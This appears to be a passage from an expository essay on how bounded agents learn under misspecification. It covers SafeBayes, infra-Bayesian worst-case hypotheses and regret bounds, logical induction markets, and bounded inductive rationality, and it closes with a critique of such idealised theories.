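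Estimates of hidden quantities can also fail. If one machine makes coins with a bias of 1/3 and another makes coins with a bias of 2/3, the first agent becomes nearly certain which machine made its coin, though the flips contain no information about that. Causal structure is even harder to learn. An agent with no hypothesis about air pressure might notice that storms follow a falling barometer and conclude that the falling needle causes the storms. It would forecast storms well but try to prevent them by holding the needle still.

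The barometer example also shows why a bound on prediction loss doesn't guarantee good actions. The agent's forecasts are good as long as it leaves the needle alone, but they are unreliable about what would happen if it moved the needle. The known optimality results for AIXI all assume realizability, so they don't cover such cases.

Even the loss guarantee applies only to hypotheses with positive prior weight, and an agent can give positive weight to at most countably many. In *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, Ryabko (2019) proves that there is an uncountable set of hypotheses for which every Bayesian mixture can fall behind the best member by a fixed amount per observation, while another prediction method keeps its average shortfall near zero. He advises enlarging the model until it surely includes whatever generates the data. Anything completely unknown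 can be included as an arbitrary sequence, even if that means the agent will never predict that part well.

### A wrong assumption about noise

The tie between the coin's two hypotheses might seem to explain its behaviour. Statisticians have often expected Bayesian learning to settle on a single hypothesis when that hypothesis is closest to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tested this on linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

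The task was to predict a number $Y$ from up to 50 other numbers, of which only the first four mattered:

$$Y = 0.1\,(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4) + \text{noise}$$

The learner considered hypotheses that used none of the variables, the first one, the first two and so on, with less prior weight on those that used more variables. They all assumed that the noise had the same variance at every data point. This was true in the control experiment, where the variance was 1/40. In the other experiment, a coin flip decided whether each point was ordinary, with a noise variance of 1/20, or "easy", with $Y$ and all the variables exactly zero. The average variance was still 1/40, and the best available hypothesis was still the one with four variables and the right coefficients.

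Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. In the control experiment, Bayesian learning did very well, and raising the number of variables from 50 to 100 made no difference. With the easy points included, it put most of its weight on hypotheses with many irrelevant variables, even though those points lay exactly on the line it was supposed to find. It predicted $Y$ badly and underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but only with far more data, and recovery took longer with 100 variables than with 50.

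The same learner can achieve a better log loss than the best single hypothesis. The complicated hypotheses agree with one another where all the variables are zero and disagree elsewhere, so their average forecasts less noise at these easy points than at the others. The data do have this pattern, but no single hypothesis can express it. The learner trades accuracy about the mean of $Y$ for accuracy about its spread, so it can have a good log loss even when its estimate of the mean is bad.

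Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability of the evidence to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(e \mid h)^{\eta}\,P(h)$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, and setting $\eta = 0$ prevents any learning. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ from the data. With the easy points included, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach the same accuracy as in the control experiment, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. They admit choosing the set-up to cause trouble and leave open how often real data behave like this.

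Learning more slowly doesn't add the missing hypothesis. With $\eta$ fixed at one half, the coin agent would need a lead of 20 instead of 10 to become 99.9% sure. It would still swing back and forth forever, but its swings would take about four times as long.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

All the hypotheses so far assign a probability to everything the agent might observe, including things it has no way of predicting. Infra-Bayesianism does not require this. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) propose that an agent too small to learn the true environment can still learn some of that environment's properties.

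In their simplest example, the world is an endless sequence of bits. The hypothesis "every even bit is 0" leaves the odd bits unconstrained. They represent it as the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0. In some of these distributions the odd bits are coin flips, in others they spell out a message, and in others no computer could calculate them.

The set is convex, which means that if two distributions are in it, so is any weighted average of them. For a single coin flip, a convex set is an interval of probabilities. In an AXRP podcast interview (2021), Kosoy gives the example of a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. The use of such sets comes from an older field called imprecise probability.

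A set of distributions doesn't give a single expected value, so the agent uses the lowest one. For a set $\Psi$ and a reward $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]$$

Kosoy and Appel imagine an adversary called Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and picks the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. The agent chooses the policy whose worst case is best.

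Suppose that before each bit, the agent can bet a dollar at even odds that the bit will be 0. It bets on each even-numbered bit, because it wins under every distribution in the set, and declines to bet on each odd-numbered bit, because it would lose under some distribution in the set. It is therefore sure to win a dollar every two bits, whatever the odd-numbered bits are.

Replacing the set with an average of its members would lose this advantage, because the average is a single distribution and so makes definite predictions about the odd bits. In a later interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy warns that bad predictions about the odd bits can prevent a Bayesian from learning the rule for the even ones.

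For instance, suppose a Bayesian has two hypotheses. Under A, the even bits are all 0 and each odd bit has a 90% chance of being 1. Under B, every bit is a fair coin flip. In fact, the even bits are all 0, and three quarters of the odd bits are 0 as well. A's log loss averages 2.53 bits per pair of even and odd bits, all of it from the odd bit, while B's is 2 bits per pair. After 100 pairs, A is about 53 bits behind, and the Bayesian is practically certain that the even bits are random, even though they have all been 0, as A predicted.

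Solomonoff induction has a much longer list of hypotheses, which includes the rule for the even bits combined with every computable pattern for the odd ones. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that its normalised version learns such rules, but it may learn them slowly. In sequences where every bit appears twice, the error on the repeated bits tends to zero, but *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that the errors can add up to infinity. For a computable sequence with a description of $k$ bits, by contrast, the total error is at most about $0.7k$.

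Nobody has proved that ordinary Solomonoff induction also learns rules that involve chance, such as "each even bit has a one-in-three chance of being 1". *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves this for a version that can consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may also consult it.

Kosoy calls Bayesian agents dogmatic because they are certain that the world is simple enough to compute. This criticism doesn't apply to AIXI's predictions, since their loss guarantee holds in any world, but it does apply to convergence and to choosing actions.

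### How the agent learns

An infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior, but the prior gives weights to sets instead of to single distributions. With weight $w_i$ on the set $\Psi_i$, a policy $\pi$ scores

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{\mu \in \Psi_i} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\text{reward} \mid \pi]$$

One set might contain the distributions in which every even bit is 0, another those in which every even bit is 1, and a third those in which each odd bit copies the bit before it. The first two can't both be right, but the first and third can.

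Updating takes more care than in the Bayesian case, because an agent that simply applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately may abandon its own best plan. Kosoy and Appel show this with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent may be in either of two environments, and it has no probabilities for them. In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

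Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly right. That leaves two plans, if the agent can't randomise:

| | Always say "tails" | Name the side that came up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in Copy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected reward in Reverse Heads | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The agent should plan to say "tails" every time. But if the coin lands heads and the agent then considers only what can still happen, saying "heads" gives 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" gives 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

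The remedy is to record the reward expected from the branch that didn't happen. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have received 1 in Copy and 0.5 in Reverse Heads. That branch had a probability of one half, so the agent adds 0.5 and 0.25, respectively, to half the reward it can still get. Saying "heads" then scores 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, and saying "tails" scores 0.5 and 0.75, as in the table.

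After an update, each member of the set therefore consists of a probability distribution $\mu$, a factor $\lambda$ for how likely the observed branch was, and a constant $b$ for the reward expected in the other branches. The member's value is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in different terms. She and Appel connected it with reinforcement learning.

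### What the agent is guaranteed

If the true world lies in one of the sets, the agent can eventually do about as well as if it had known that set from the start. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, make this precise. A model $M$ gives a set of distributions $M(a)$ for each action $a$, and $f^M(a)$ is the worst expected reward for that action. An environment $\theta$ is consistent with $M$, written $\theta \models M$, if it always draws what the agent observes from a distribution in $M(a)$. It may choose a different one every time and may react to everything the agent has done. The agent's regret over $T$ turns is

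$$\mathrm{Reg}(M, T) = \max_{\theta \,\models\, M} \left( T \cdot \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \right)$$

The first term is what the agent would be sure to get on average by always playing the safest action, and the second is what it actually expects to get. For two standard families of problems, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$. With 100 times as many turns, the bound on total regret is about ten times as large, so the bound on average regret per turn is about a tenth as large.

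One of their examples is a household robot that can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with ordinary probabilities. The people in the house are much harder to predict, and their behaviour may depend on what the robot did before. The robot can set only limits on their behaviour and still have a guarantee, whereas a Bayesian robot would also need a true hypothesis about the people.

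Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and its guarantee requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) illustrates this requirement with two possible worlds. In one, taking action A first leads to heaven forever and taking action B first leads to hell. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. No agent, Bayesian or infra-Bayesian, can have low regret in both worlds.

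### Infra-Bayesian agents in experiments

For several years the theory had no working implementation. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (May 2026) built a small one and compared it with classical agents. Most of their tasks are bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out.

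In the first test, the infra-Bayesian agent had a set with only one member. Its choices and regret on four two-armed bandits exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent, as they should.

In the next task, the chance of a reward could change at every step, within known limits of 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 rewards per step. Its worst-case regret was lower than the classical agents', but each classical agent started out certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

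They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. The agent took only the first box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is optimal for the payoffs they used. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative task is a bandit with a trap. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000, while in a safe world it has no such risk. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but none for whether the world is risky, whereas the Bayesian agents have a prior for that too. The greedy Bayesian agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. The one that uses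 Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts as if it were true.

| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
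| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But where nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. Pulling the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so its regret was equivalent to 99 such pulls. The agent learned which arm gave better rewards but avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap.

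These results are better evidence about bad priors than about missing hypotheses. The Bayesian agents in the trap task gave the risky world at least 1% of the weight, so realizability held. Aryal and colleagues describe the implementation as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, no changing state and few hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

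### Whether the worst case is too cautious

The trap task supports the common objection that sensible people don't plan for the worst. Anyone could have a stroke in the next minute, but people still make plans for the afternoon.

Infra-Bayesians answer that the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. For example, a hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and an agent that learns that the limit holds will plan accordingly. An agent that also has hypotheses about the odd bits can make a few bets on them and stop if it keeps losing. Appel and Kosoy add that several models may be true of the same world. The guarantee holds for each of them, so the agent's long-run average reward is at least roughly what the most favourable true model guarantees. According to a reply in the forum discussion *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the reason for assuming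 the worst case is to prove that an agent's expected utility will not fall below some level, not to express a gloomy view of the world.

This answers the objection about the stroke, but the agent's behaviour then depends heavily on which questions it leaves open. In the trap task, Aryal and colleagues did not give the agent a probability that the world was risky. With a probability of 1%, it would have behaved like the greedy Bayesian, which did much better in safe worlds and much worse in risky ones. The theory doesn't determine which of these designs to use.

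The guarantee can also be too weak when the world is more favourable than expected. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes agents that meet the guarantee while behaving foolishly. For example, an agent might incur a loss of 3 for each bad observation and 1 for each foolish action. Its hypotheses only limit how likely a bad observation can be on each turn, and it acts foolishly as long as good and bad observations strictly alternate.

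If the limit is below 100%, a long alternation is so unlikely that the policy hardly affects the agent's expected loss. If there is no limit, Murphy could cause a loss of 3 on every turn, and so would not alternate, which causes a loss of only 2.5 per turn (1.5 from the observations and 1 from the agent's foolishness). The policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis. But in a real world that happens to alternate, the agent needlessly loses 1 on every turn.

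Adding the hypothesis that every second observation is good would rule this policy out, since the agent could then be sure of losing no more than 1.5 per turn. A hypothesis can also help if it describes the world only partially. Suppose observations are bad on turns whose numbers aren't divisible by any square larger than 1, which is about 61% of turns. The partial hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is good limits the average loss to 2, while an agent that acts foolishly throughout would lose about 2.8.

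The agent needs hypotheses that account for most of its good luck. The essay compares an agent without them to someone who has learned that hot stoves burn but believes that an evil god controls everything else. After enough unexplained good luck, this person has no plan for the situation and might as well touch the stove. The essay calls the guarantees proved so far "pretty weak" but an improvement on the classical ones.

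One suggested remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything the agent can't model. But it is hard to choose the period to average over. If good and bad luck come in longer and longer stretches, any limit on the average over a fixed number of turns will eventually fail. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life avoids this problem, but the agent might have to spend half its life testing it.

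## When a stronger reasoner can see the error

An agent can have a true hypothesis and all the observations it needs and still be wrong, because it hasn't had time to work out what follows from them. The digits of π are the standard example. They follow from the definition of π, so an agent can learn more about them only by calculating.

Suppose an agent has to bet on digits of π that are too far along for it to compute, and it gives each of the ten possible values a probability of 10%. Each value makes up about a tenth of the trillions of digits that computers have calculated, so the agent is probably well calibrated.

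Now suppose the agent trades at these probabilities. A contract pays 1 if a certain digit is 7 and 0 if it isn't, and the agent will buy or sell it for 0.10. A reasoner with a faster computer has already worked out the digit. If it is 7, this reasoner buys the contract and gains 0.90. If it is anything else, the reasoner sells the contract and gains 0.10. Since about one digit in ten is a 7, the average gain per contract is

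$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

Someone who could work out only whether each digit is odd or even would gain less. When the digit is odd, a contract on 7 is worth 0.20 to them, so they buy it and gain 0.10 on average. When the digit is even, they sell and gain 0.10 for certain. Whether someone can exploit the agent's beliefs therefore depends on how much they can compute. Someone with no more computing power than the agent would gain nothing on average and would find no fault in its beliefs.

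### Why no agent can avoid every losing bet

Uncertainty about the digits of π is logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from empirical uncertainty by imagining a computer whose program you know. If you are unsure of the output because you didn't see the coin toss that set the input, your uncertainty is empirical. It is logical if you know the input but haven't worked out what the program does with it, since you could then find the answer just by thinking.

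Probability theory does not allow for the second case. It requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. In logic, every true mathematical statement follows from any statement. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The same gap appears in science. Astronomers had known about Mercury's unexplained orbit for decades when Einstein worked out that general relativity predicts it. His calculation counted as strong evidence for the theory, although nobody had observed anything new. An ideal Bayesian could not have learned anything from the calculation, because it would have known everything the theory predicts from the start.

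The gap also exposes a real agent to Dutch books. If a far digit is 3, anyone who buys a contract on 3 from the agent for 0.10 is certain to gain 0.90, even though the agent's only mistake was not knowing the digit.

More effort would not solve the problem. MIRI points out in *Embedded World-Models* that no computable set of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, such as ordinary arithmetic. If one existed, a program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in turn and accept each sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable given those it had already accepted. This would produce a complete and consistent set of answers, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies no program can do.

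An agent could instead start from computable probabilities that break some of the laws, and update them by Bayes' rule whenever it proves something. But then none of its hypotheses is correct, and its beliefs swing wildly, like those of the agent whose only two hypotheses about a fair coin were both false.

One way to avoid this problem is to count only the Dutch books that someone could find with a quick calculation. Logical induction turns this idea into a definition.

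### Prices that no fast trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. On day $n$, the reasoner gives each sentence $\phi$ of a formal language a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1. A share in $\phi$ is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its own prices.

Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. On day $n$ it might output every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The reasoner should price theorems well long before the process outputs them.

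A trader is a program that issues orders to buy and sell shares each day. Its running time on day $n$ must stay below some fixed polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$. Its orders can depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in an order.

Many of the sentences a trader has bet on will still be unsettled, so its shares have no definite value yet. The definition therefore values them in every plausible world, meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". If $T_i$ is what the trader bought and sold on day $i$, including the cash it paid or received, and $\mathbb{W}$ is a plausible world, the trader's possible net worths form the set

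$$\Bigl\{\, \mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Bigr) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \Bigr\}.$$

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit, which means the trader can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader that happens to know a single digit of π gains at most 90 cents on each share it buys in that digit's correct value. If the market then corrects the price, the trader hasn't exploited it, so the criterion allows isolated errors like this one and rules out only those that go on forever.

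A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose that neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is provable, but "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is. Ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the proof appears, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by describing one. Suppose at first that there is only one trader. At any set of prices, the algorithm could raise the price of whatever the trader would buy and lower the price of whatever it would sell. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys sentences only at the full $1 and sells them only at $0, so it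 cannot make a profit.

The algorithm searches for prices close enough to this point that the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true. The trader's total gains over all days are then less than $1.

With more than one trader, the price is a compromise. Suppose one trader orders $0.9 - p$ shares of a sentence at price $p$ and another orders $0.3 - p$, where a negative order means selling. Their orders cancel at a price of 0.60, where the first trader buys 0.3 shares from the second. If the sentence is true, the first trader gains 12 cents and the second loses 12 cents.

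To deal with all polynomial-time traders, the algorithm combines them into one large trading firm. It works from a list that contains every such trader and runs the first $n$ of them on day $n$. Each has a budget, and the algorithm shrinks any order that could lose more than the budget in some plausible world. If $B^{k,b}_n$ is the order of trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars, the firm's order is

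$$F_n = \sum_{k} \sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\, B^{k,b}_n.$$

If some trader could make unlimited gains with limited risk, the firm could too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's shares and can lose at most $2 on all the other traders together. But the algorithm sets prices at which the firm never gains more than $1 in total, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

The traders play a role similar to a Bayesian agent's hypotheses. A trader that loses money has a smaller budget and so less influence on prices, just as a hypothesis that predicts badly loses weight. But a trader doesn't have to make predictions about everything. It can bet that every even bit in a sequence is 0 without betting on the odd bits, much as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the odd bits unspecified.

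### What a logical inductor learns

Philosophers and logicians have proposed many features that a reasoner about logic should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 of them. They designed their algorithm to have only two, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten of the others follow. The typical proof describes a trader that would make unlimited gains if the algorithm lacked the feature.

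For example, suppose the price of a sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents. A trader could buy a share whenever the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents per swing. A logical inductor rules out unlimited profits of this kind, so its probabilities can't swing forever. Each probability converges to a limit, and these limits satisfy the laws of probability, with every theorem assigned probability 1.

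A logical inductor can also assign high probability to true statements before they are proved. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. The statement "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but checking it means running the program, which may take until long after day $n$. The inductor's probability for this statement on day $n$ still tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The inductor's probabilities for the three possible outputs also tend towards a sum of 1, even while it can't determine which output is correct.

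This theorem implies that a logical inductor must learn the actual digits of π. A trader can compute the $n$th digit in polynomial time, so the inductor can't keep giving each possible value of that digit a probability of 10% on day $n$.

To find digits that remain too hard to compute, Garrabrant and colleagues choose positions that grow according to the Ackermann function. In its usual form, this puts the first three positions at 3, 7 and 61, while the fourth has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Suppose that no fast method, even one that uses the market's prices, can select a subset of these digits in which 7s are unusually common or rare. Then the inductor's probability that the $n$th of these digits is a 7 tends to 10%. The weak agent holds the same belief, but here it is reasonable in the precise sense that no fast trader can make unlimited gains from it.

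Calibration is harder to guarantee. Suppose a statement is true if a particular distant digit of π is even and false otherwise. The next 10 statements all depend in the same way on a second digit, the next 100 on a third and the next 1,000 on a fourth. A reasoner that can't predict these digits should give every statement a probability of 50%. But once all four digits are known, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 statements will have turned out the same way, so the reasoner looks badly calibrated even though its probabilities were the best available. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is calibrated in the long run if the share of true statements converges. Otherwise they can show only that it keeps returning to good calibration.

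Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, and their limiting probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but it would own more and more shares that might each be worth $1.

This open-mindedness also lets a logical inductor learn from experience. We can add symbols for observations, which the axioms don't constrain. For every string of observations, the inductor's limiting probability is then at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns. By the dominance argument, its total log loss exceeds Solomonoff's by at most a constant. These limits, however, describe a reasoner with unlimited time to compute.

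A logical inductor can't become certain of every true generalisation as it sees more and more instances. No computable method can do this and also have fully consistent beliefs in the limit. For example, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent. But for any computable function $f$, it learns to expect that no proof of up to $f(n)$ symbols derives a contradiction from them.

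### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Arithmetic can describe any computation, including the logical inductor itself, so the inductor assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. These become accurate over time. Eventually, if its probability for some sentence on day $n$ is clearly between 60% and 70%, then on that day it is nearly certain that the probability is in that range.

Self-reference could still cause trouble, as it did for the mapmaker whose map the road builders set out to prove wrong. Consider a sentence that states:

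> On day $n$, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 80%.

The sentence is true if its price is below 80 cents, so traders can then profit by buying it, and false if the price is 80 cents or more, so they can profit by selling. The inductor's probability for such sentences tends to 80%, and ends up so close that no fast trader can tell which side of 80% it is on.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you think this claim is: "At ten tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you grow confident that the claim is true, you have reason to doubt it, but that doubt makes the claim more likely to be true. By ten, your probability should be so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a number below 80%.

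This is why the orders have to be continuous. A trader that could react to the exact price would buy at anything below 80 cents and sell at anything else, and no price would stop it from profiting. The inductor must also take longer to run than the traders. If a trader could compute the day's prices in polynomial time, it could determine whether the sentence was true before placing its order and profit every time.

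A logical inductor also comes to trust its future self. Its present probability for a sentence approaches the probability it expects to have later:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\bigr],$$

where $f(n)$ is some later day. If it learned that it would one day give a statement more than 95%, it would give the statement roughly that much now. It makes an exception for paradoxical sentences, where it can tell in advance that its future self will get the answer wrong.

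### What the guarantees cost

All these guarantees are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day. The same is true for any finite number of days, so an agent could hold absurd beliefs for its first million years and still meet the criterion.

No program can calculate, in general, how long a theorem's price will take to approach $1. Suppose one could take any sentence and any price below $1, such as 99 cents, and compute a day by which the sentence must be trading above that price if it is a theorem. We could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence were not a theorem, its price would settle below $1 and eventually miss one of these deadlines. This method would decide what is provable in arithmetic, which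 no program can do.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for their algorithm, because the running time depends on details such as the order of the list of traders. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It finds prices by brute force and has no way of deciding which questions are worth thinking about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

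A stronger reasoner can also profit from a logical inductor, because the criterion only defines which errors count as irrational for a given amount of computing. Someone who knew the Ackermann digits of π, for example, could keep gaining 0.18 per contract. Garrabrant and colleagues limited the traders to polynomial time for convenience. A stricter limit would give an inductor that could run faster but would miss more patterns.

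### Bounded inductive rationality

A logical inductor only has beliefs, and using them to choose actions raises further difficulties. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to choices. In each round $t$, the agent faces a set of options, picks one, estimates its reward as $\alpha_t$, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a method that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$. The hypotheses might be all programs that run within some time limit, or all neural networks of a certain size.

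The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

Second, it needs a reason for ignoring a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. It must have followed the hypothesis's advice in a set of test rounds $M$, and the record of those tests,

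$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t),$$

must fall without limit over the rounds $T$ in which the agent ignores it.

In one of their examples, the agent chooses in each round between a sure payment $x_t$ and a bet that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. Assume that the agent can't predict these digits. One hypothesis always takes the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. It always keeps this promise, so the agent can ignore it only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at or above $x_t$. Another hypothesis always takes the bet and promises 0.49. The digits average 0.5, so it does better than it promised, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at or above 0.49 as well. The same argument works for any other promise below 0.5, such as 0.499.

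The agent's estimates therefore approach at least the larger of $x_t$ and one half, and by the first condition it must earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the digit when $x_t$ is below one half and the sure payment when it is above. If the sure payments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this earns an average of 0.625, while always taking the same option earns 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money until it can't outbid the others. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance, such as $1/(t\,i^2)$ in round $t$ for the $i$th one on the list. Over time each hypothesis receives an unlimited total, so the agent never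 stops testing one that keeps promising more. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so on average the agent's estimates don't stay too high.

This agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses. If they run in time proportional to $g(t)$, it runs in time proportional to $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ can grow arbitrarily slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, every agent that meets the criterion needs this extra time. To judge every method that runs within some time limit, an agent has to exceed that limit itself, as Soares's limited inductor did.

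The theory can also handle an option whose value depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose option A gives a certain reward of one half, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew every logical consequence would face a contradiction, because it would know which option it was going to choose and would then prefer the other. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to choose A nearly every time, because following the hypothesis that recommends A always yields the promised reward, while choosing B always yields nothing.

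It lacks some of the strengths of a logical inductor. It doesn't assign probabilities to mathematical statements in general, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could make its estimates logically consistent. It considers only the reward in the current round. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so it doesn't have to bet sensibly on the first digit it sees. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell an agent at what odds to bet on a particular unproved conjecture.

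### Whether such ideals say anything about real agents

A commenter on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* doubts that theories of this type could ever guide an embedded agent. The theories recommend searching through all the strategies a real agent could carry out and following whatever has worked best. This rule performs well because it can draw on every one of those strategies, but a real agent usually can't carry out the rule itself. For example, Solomonoff induction weighs all computable predictors but is not computable, and the logical induction algorithm combines polynomial-time traders but takes longer than polynomial time.

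Any agent someone builds is a single member of $S$. It may be wise for it to average several models or prefer simple ones, but it must do so within its one strategy. According to the critic, the theories describe only the added benefit of doing these things on a scale that no real agent can manage. A strong chess player may make much the same moves as someone who consults every possible chess player and gives more weight to those with better records, but the strong player isn't following that rule, even approximately, because they consult nobody else.

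The critic accepts that a theory can be valuable without being practical, but objects that this kind of theory can't explain why one practical method comes closer to the ideal than another. The programmer has a different complaint, which is that nobody could ever run the theorist's model.

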